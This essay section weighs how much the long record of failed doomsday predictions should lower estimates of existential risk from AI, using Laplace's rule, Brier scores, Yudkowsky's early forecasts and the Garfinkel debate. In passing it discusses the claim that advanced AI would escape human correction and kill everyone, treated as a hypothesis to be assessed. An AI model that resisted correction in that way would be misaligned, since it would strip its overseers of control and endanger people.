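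In a comment under the essay, an AI agent called Luci argues that if it is arbitrary to say that AI is different from everything before it, it is just as arbitrary to say that AI is relevantly the same as coffee or a past panic. Luci concludes that people should be very uncertain, and that uncertainty about something so dangerous is a reason for caution. The first conclusion seems right, but the second needs more support, because being very uncertain is compatible with risk estimates of both 0.01% and 30%, which justify very different amounts of caution.

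*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 exchange on a mailing list for people interested in the future, contains a more ingenious proposal for identifying the exceptions. One participant suggested collecting every case in which somebody predicted an event they called unprecedented, checking how often the event happened, and sorting the cases by their other features to see which features went with successful predictions. The other replied that you can't just make up a reference class if none is obvious. Unfortunately, nobody seems to have collected the data, which would probably show that such predictions have a poor record with some spectacular exceptions.

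In the late 1990s investors said that the usual ways of valuing a company no longer applied to internet businesses, and after March 2000 the Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value. In the early 1940s some physicists said that one bomb could destroy a city. The largest bombs then in use held a few tonnes of explosive, so anyone judging by past bombs would have called the idea absurd, but the Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tonnes. The physicists could point to a specific cause, the nuclear chain reaction, which released energy in a way that no earlier explosive did, and they produced one in Chicago in December 1942. The investors could also point to something new, but the internet did not change the fact that shares have value because companies eventually make profits.

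A difference between a current warning and a failed prediction matters if it concerns whatever made the prediction fail. Camping's prediction failed because the symbolic meaning of 17 has no influence on earthquakes. AI warnings don't depend on anything like that, so his failure is very little evidence against them. Ehrlich's failure is a much more relevant precedent because he underestimated how well people would adapt. To distinguish their case from his, people who warn about AI have to explain why people won't adapt this time. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that there would be no second chance after the first failure. That addresses the right problem, though Barnett and colleagues dispute it.

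Any feature used to distinguish a warning from failed prophecies must also be applied to claims that its supporters dislike. *The Jupiter Effect* proposed a physical mechanism, Browning gave a probability for his earthquake, Jeremiah stated a condition, and the Watch Tower Society spoke as an institution. None of these features is therefore a sufficient reason to ignore the record of failed prophecies. It is more telling if outsiders have tested the links in a warning's causal chain and the links have held, as they did for ozone depletion before the treaty but not for the planetary effects that Gribbin and Plagemann proposed.

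By that standard, the record of failed predictions counts more against some parts of the AI argument than others. The claim that machines would come to rival human experts once sounded like earlier announcements of a new world, and critics could fairly point out that those had failed. It has since passed too many tests to be grouped with them. The claim that such machines would escape correction and kill everyone has passed far fewer, so the record still counts somewhat against it, especially the failed predictions of people like Ehrlich, who were sure that nobody would find a way out.

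## How far a record of failures should lower an estimate

Someone who accepts that failed prophecies are some evidence against a new warning still has to decide how much. Suppose a critic has collected 200 predictions of the end of the world, all of which failed, and wants to know the chance that the next one will come true. (The 200 is only an illustration, since nobody has an agreed count.)

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this in the eighteenth century. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If it has not happened in 200 trials, the chance is 1 in 202, or about 0.5%.

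The rule starts from ignorance about how often such predictions come true. Call the unknown rate *r*, and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The chance of 200 failures in a row is then (1 − *r*)<sup>200</sup>, which is tiny unless *r* is small. Averaging *r* over the values that remain plausible gives

$$\frac{\int_0^1 r(1-r)^{200}\,dr}{\int_0^1 (1-r)^{200}\,dr} = \frac{1/(201 \times 202)}{1/201} = \frac{1}{202}$$

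This calculation assumes that every prediction has the same chance of coming true and that each is a separate trial. If the 200 are really 20 ideas, each repeated ten times with a new date, the rule gives 1 in 22. It also assumes that the very first prophecy had an even chance of being true, which is far too generous. (Freitas-Groff's formula starts from a different neutral guess and would give 1 in 402.)

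The rule is even weaker for predictions of extinction, because nobody would have survived to record one that came true. If survivors can learn nothing about the risk from having survived, the rule's estimate for these predictions stays at its starting value of one half, however many of them fail. That estimate reflects a lack of usable evidence, so it is no reason to expect the end of the world.

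Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what causes day and night. His rule is for people who know only the count of past outcomes, and it would suit another predicted date from Camping fairly well.

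### Certainties and small chances

Unlike Camping's prophecy, a 10% warning isn't refuted when its date passes without a disaster. If the estimates are accurate, about nine in ten such warnings should pass that way, so a critic who counts each one as a failed prophecy is treating accurate estimates as errors.

Suppose ten people each give a different disaster a 10% chance of happening by some date, and the disasters are independent. If their estimates are right, the chance that none of the disasters happens is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, whereas that result would be certain if there were no danger. Ten failures therefore cut the odds that the estimates are right, rather than that there was no danger, by a factor of about three. Someone who began at even odds should still give the estimates a 26% chance of being right. It would take 29 such failures to cut the odds by a factor of 20, or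 about 300 if each warning had given only a 1% chance.

Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A prophecy made with certainty scores 1, the worst possible score, if it fails, while a 10% warning scores 0.01 if the disaster doesn't happen. If forecasters give each of ten disasters a 10% chance and one happens, their average score is 0.09, which is better than the 0.10 they would have got by giving each a 0% chance.

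Ten warnings about the same disaster aren't independent, because they all turn out right or wrong together. Most estimates of the risk from AI are like this. If a hundred researchers each put the risk at 10%, they have made something close to one forecast, and a decade without the disaster wouldn't count as a hundred failures.

A forecast can also be old without having passed its deadline. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the term "singularity", said in 1993 that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) kept the same dates in *The Technological Singularity*. That period has four years left, though a critic could easily list the forecast among predictions that people have been making for decades.

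### Mixing the record with a separate estimate

Most people are unsure whether warnings about AI belong with the failed prophecies. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that they do, in which case the 1 in 202 applies, and a 70% chance that they don't, in which case this person trusts a separate estimate of 10%. The overall probability is

$$0.3 \times \frac{1}{202} + 0.7 \times 10\% \approx 7.1\%$$

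The table shows how the result changes with the weight on "same kind as the failed prophecies" and with the number of failures. The separate estimate stays at 10%.

| Weight on "same kind" | 20 failures | 200 failures | 2,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 30% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

After the first couple of hundred failures, further ones barely lower the estimate. If a critic is 30% sure that AI warnings are the same kind of claim as the failed predictions, going from 200 failures to 2,000 lowers the estimate from 7.1% to 7.0%. With 200 failures, being 90% sure instead of 30% lowers it to 1.4%. To get below 1% with 200 failures, the critic has to be about 95% sure, and a longer list of failures doesn't show that AI warnings are the same kind of claim.

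Adding lesser fears to the list of failed doomsday predictions makes it longer but less relevant. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist, said at a conference in December 2024 that everything from trains to electricity had been considered the end of the world at some point. Victorian doctors did worry that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, but that was not a fear about the end of the world.

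The record of failures should lower a near-certain estimate much more than a low one. If the separate estimate is 95%, the same 30% doubt lowers it to about 67%, and the odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Lowering an estimate from 10% to 7.1% cuts the odds by less than a third.

The 10% in this calculation has to be what the person would believe if the failed prophecies were irrelevant. Ord's 10% is his overall judgement and may already allow for the chance that the whole argument is confused. Discounting his figure for the record of failures may therefore count the same doubt twice.

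### What carries over between unlike claims

A failed date for the Second Coming is some evidence about how well people judge predictions of doom, though it is no evidence about neural networks. Camping, Browning and *The Jupiter Effect* each convinced an audience, and each was wrong. Anyone who finds such a prediction convincing should therefore ask how often people have been equally convinced by false ones.

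Adding detail to a prediction can make it easier to believe, even though it makes the prediction less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher figure, though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The detail in a scenario like *AI 2027* can mislead readers in the same way. The bias can also make people underrate a danger that nobody has described vividly.

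Suppose a listener gives an AI catastrophe a 2% chance and then hears an argument for it. She thinks an argument is ten times as likely to seem this good if its conclusion is true, so she raises her estimate to 17%. Then she learns how many false prophecies have had intelligent believers, and decides that three times is more realistic. Her estimate should fall to about 6%. This correction is large, but it can't take her below her original 2%, and it applies only to what she believed because the argument sounded good. Failed prophecies such as Camping's don't affect the accuracy of METR's figures on how long a task AI can complete.

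Rode and Fischbeck noticed that confident climate forecasts seem to get extra attention, and the same is probably true of confident warnings about AI. This is a reason to discount headlines about AI and to distrust lists of famous failures, which leave out the modest forecasts that nobody reported.

### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

A speaker's own past forecasts are more relevant evidence than other people's failed forecasts. Many of Yudkowsky's are on record because he began writing about the future on mailing lists as a teenager.

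In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, written to a stranger when he was 17, Yudkowsky (1996) predicted that "human history ends in less than thirty years". He reasoned that the brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, that computers performed 10<sup>12</sup>, and that their power doubled every 18 months. Closing that 100,000-fold gap would take between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 25 years. Computers would then do the research themselves, so the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it nine, then four and a half, and so on. These doublings would take three years in total, which gave him a date of about 2025.

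He also called these arguments "totally implausible", too optimistic in some ways and too pessimistic in others. The thirty years ended on 28 November 2026, and human history has continued. He predicted that computers would match human researchers in the early 2020s, which was also too early, but only by a few years if the forecasters who now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right.

By 1999 Yudkowsky was more worried about nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom and could copy themselves. In *Re: Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity was most likely to die from "grey goo", in which these machines consume the Earth, or from a nuclear war provoked by the threat of such machines. In March he wrote that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. His most realistic dates were before 2015 for a war fought with nanotechnology and 2020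 for an AI that could improve itself past human level.

That message survives in a reply, den Otter's *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999). Den Otter thought Yudkowsky had ranked the two dangers in the wrong order, overestimating nanotechnology, "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimating minds far beyond ours. Yudkowsky later came to much the same view of AI.

*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post that collects these forecasts, attributes to him a 70% chance of extinction from nanotechnology. This slightly overstates his forecast, because he didn't say how much of the 70% was due to nanotechnology.

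His most careful version is in Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*. He gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015, with 2012 as the midpoint. Then he moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier, because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments. If nobody intervened, he expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world. His remedy was to build a self-improving AI first. (The same document remarks, in a passage about jobs, that "the doomsayers and slowsayers and Luddites always prove mistaken".)

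Yudkowsky's announcement of the plan on 1 January 2000 gave 2010 as the target date. This was a goal rather than a forecast, and the plan projected AI only around 2020 at the current rate of progress. But by October the new Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, was forecasting, as its "best guess", that its own AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending on funding.

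Nobody has built nanotechnology of this kind. Yudkowsky had given at most a 5% chance that it would still not exist at the end of 2020. If a rival had given that outcome an 80% chance, the failed prediction should cut the odds in Yudkowsky's favour by a factor of at least 16.

His forecast of destruction is harder to judge. He predicted it would happen if nobody intervened, and nobody did, since the AI that was supposed to save everyone never appeared. But the nanotechnology never appeared either, so he was badly wrong about the timing, and his claim about how dangerous it would be is untested.

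In a dialogue published in 2021, Yudkowsky partly excused his younger self on the ground that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on their forecasts. However, his early paper *The Plan to Singularity* says that beliefs should take the form of "curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties", and it gives a probability distribution, though one that puts the probability in the wrong place.

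### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, used some of this history in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He wrote most of the essay after the "death with dignity" post, because he thought people, especially newcomers, were adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty out of respect for him. He argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of the existential risk from misaligned AI this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

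He gave six examples. The two clearest are the nanotechnology forecast, for which he quotes a 1999 essay in which Yudkowsky guessed "no later than 2010", and the institute's forecast of its own success. The third comes from a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and, with little computing power, writing an AI that then rapidly rewrote itself. Progress since then has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better. (Hanson had a miss of his own, since he praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand that now looks like a dead end.)

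Two more examples concern arguments about AI that Garfinkel finds weaker than Yudkowsky did. They count against Yudkowsky only for readers who already disagree with him, so they are little use to undecided readers. The last is that Yudkowsky hasn't publicly taken these misses into account. He has written at length about his early mistakes, but Garfinkel reads those essays as mainly about why Yudkowsky took so long to see the danger in AI.

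Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. Cherry-picked cases can't show how often someone is wrong. But the nanotechnology forecast matters more than a passing remark would, because it was a large part of why Yudkowsky wanted to build AI. It also resembles his present warning, since both predict that a new technology will kill everyone by default. And it led him to recommend building superintelligence as fast as possible, which he now says would kill everyone.

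Still, this is only one case, and under Laplace's rule one failure in one trial leaves a 1 in 3 chance that the next claim of the same kind will be right. That is not an estimate of the risk from AI, but it shows how far such a short record can lower one. The failure is a good reason not to accept 95% on Yudkowsky's word, but it doesn't justify going below 10%.

One reader complained that quoting a forecast Yudkowsky made at about twenty was like holding someone to a bad high-school essay. Garfinkel replied, in his later reflections on the post, that very few people that age found an organisation and spend years of their careers on such a forecast. Yudkowsky's website asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happens to have his name. That is a reason to think he has learned something since, but the forecast still counts as part of his record.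 Garfinkel also conceded that he had hardly argued for his main conclusion, because he never weighed the failed forecasts against the fact that Yudkowsky saw the problem before almost anyone else.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought that the post drew the wrong lesson. People who break new ground always have mixed records, he said, and those with no misses have mostly made no big claims. He would correct for the overconfidence and go on listening. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the main claims behind his research and Ngo gives them 10%. Ngo halves the 90%, gives the result a weight of 30%, and gives his own view the other 70%:

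$$0.3 \times 45\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 20.5\%$$

The answer would be 34% without the halving and 10% with no deference at all. Ngo thought a factor of two was small compared with the other uncertainties in deciding which projects to fund, and that it mattered more whether a thinker had identified the right considerations.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, disagreed. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. If so, preventing an engineered pandemic would save humanity's future in only one case in 10,000, because AI would destroy it in the rest. If the chance were 50%, preventing the pandemic would save that future in half of cases. Shah's argument is stronger when the question is how likely a catastrophe is, because a forecaster can have many ideas that deserve close reading and still be badly calibrated.

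In an earlier post, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto (2022) criticized Yudkowsky for implying several times that his record was excellent. Jotto wrote that a real record consists of forecasts registered in advance, with probabilities, about events clear enough for people to agree on whether they happened, and that there must be enough forecasts to rule out luck. The same standard should apply to critics, and by that standard Garfinkel's six examples don't establish a record of failure.

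Yudkowsky has made at least one forecast that comes close to the standard. In early 2022 he and Christiano recorded how likely they thought it was that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about two to one. But this is a single question, and it concerns AI progress rather than danger.

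### Crying wolf

Kevin Roose, the columnist to whom Yudkowsky gave the 99.5% figure, spoke at the same conference as Guo. He said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" and that people were discounting their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

For the charge to be fair, advocates must have said that those systems would end the world, or probably would. The best-known warnings say something else:

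- When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it was worried about fake news, spam and impersonation. It gave no probability and didn't mention extinction.
- In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. It gave no probability either, and it didn't say that GPT-4 or its successor would cause a disaster.
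- Yudkowsky's article in *Time* that month made his usual conditional prediction about *superhumanly* smart AI, which GPT-4 wasn't.
- Hinton said in 2023 that AI might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, and in December 2024 he put the chance that it would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10–20%.

Hinton's estimate is the only one of these that anyone can score yet. Spread evenly, 10–20% over 30 years is between 0.3% and 0.7% a year. Two years without the predicted catastrophe therefore lower the odds that his estimate is right, compared with an estimate of zero, by only about 1%.

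Yudkowsky usually refuses to name years, but early in 2024 he told the *Guardian* that humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than fifty, and that it could be two or ten. Two years have now passed, but he had offered that figure only as a possibility, so he hasn't been wrong yet. If the world is much the same in the late 2030s, this forecast should be counted as a failure along with his nanotechnology prediction.

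Some advocates did set their thresholds too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, because it thought they could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. It wanted developers to pause or withdraw any that they couldn't show to be "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released a freely downloadable model above the lower limit that summer, and nothing terrible came of it. Proposing a rule isn't the same as predicting disaster, just as a speed limit doesn't imply that everyone who breaks it will crash. But when a limit covers so many harmless models, people take the next one less seriously, and not unreasonably.

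How much the releases without a catastrophe should count against someone's warnings depends on the probability they gave beforehand. Suppose there have been 30 major releases. If an advocate had given each an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 30 would have been about 4%, and that advocate should have lost most of their credibility by now. At 1% each, the chance would have been 74%. It is hard to find anyone prominent who published a figure as high as 10% for a particular model, and almost as hard to find one who published any figure. Someone who says before every release that this one *might* be dangerous, without saying how likely that is, can never be proved wrong. Such a person deserves less credit than Hinton, who gave a range for smarter-than-human AI that ends in 2043 and can fairly be criticized if machines still can't outthink people by then.
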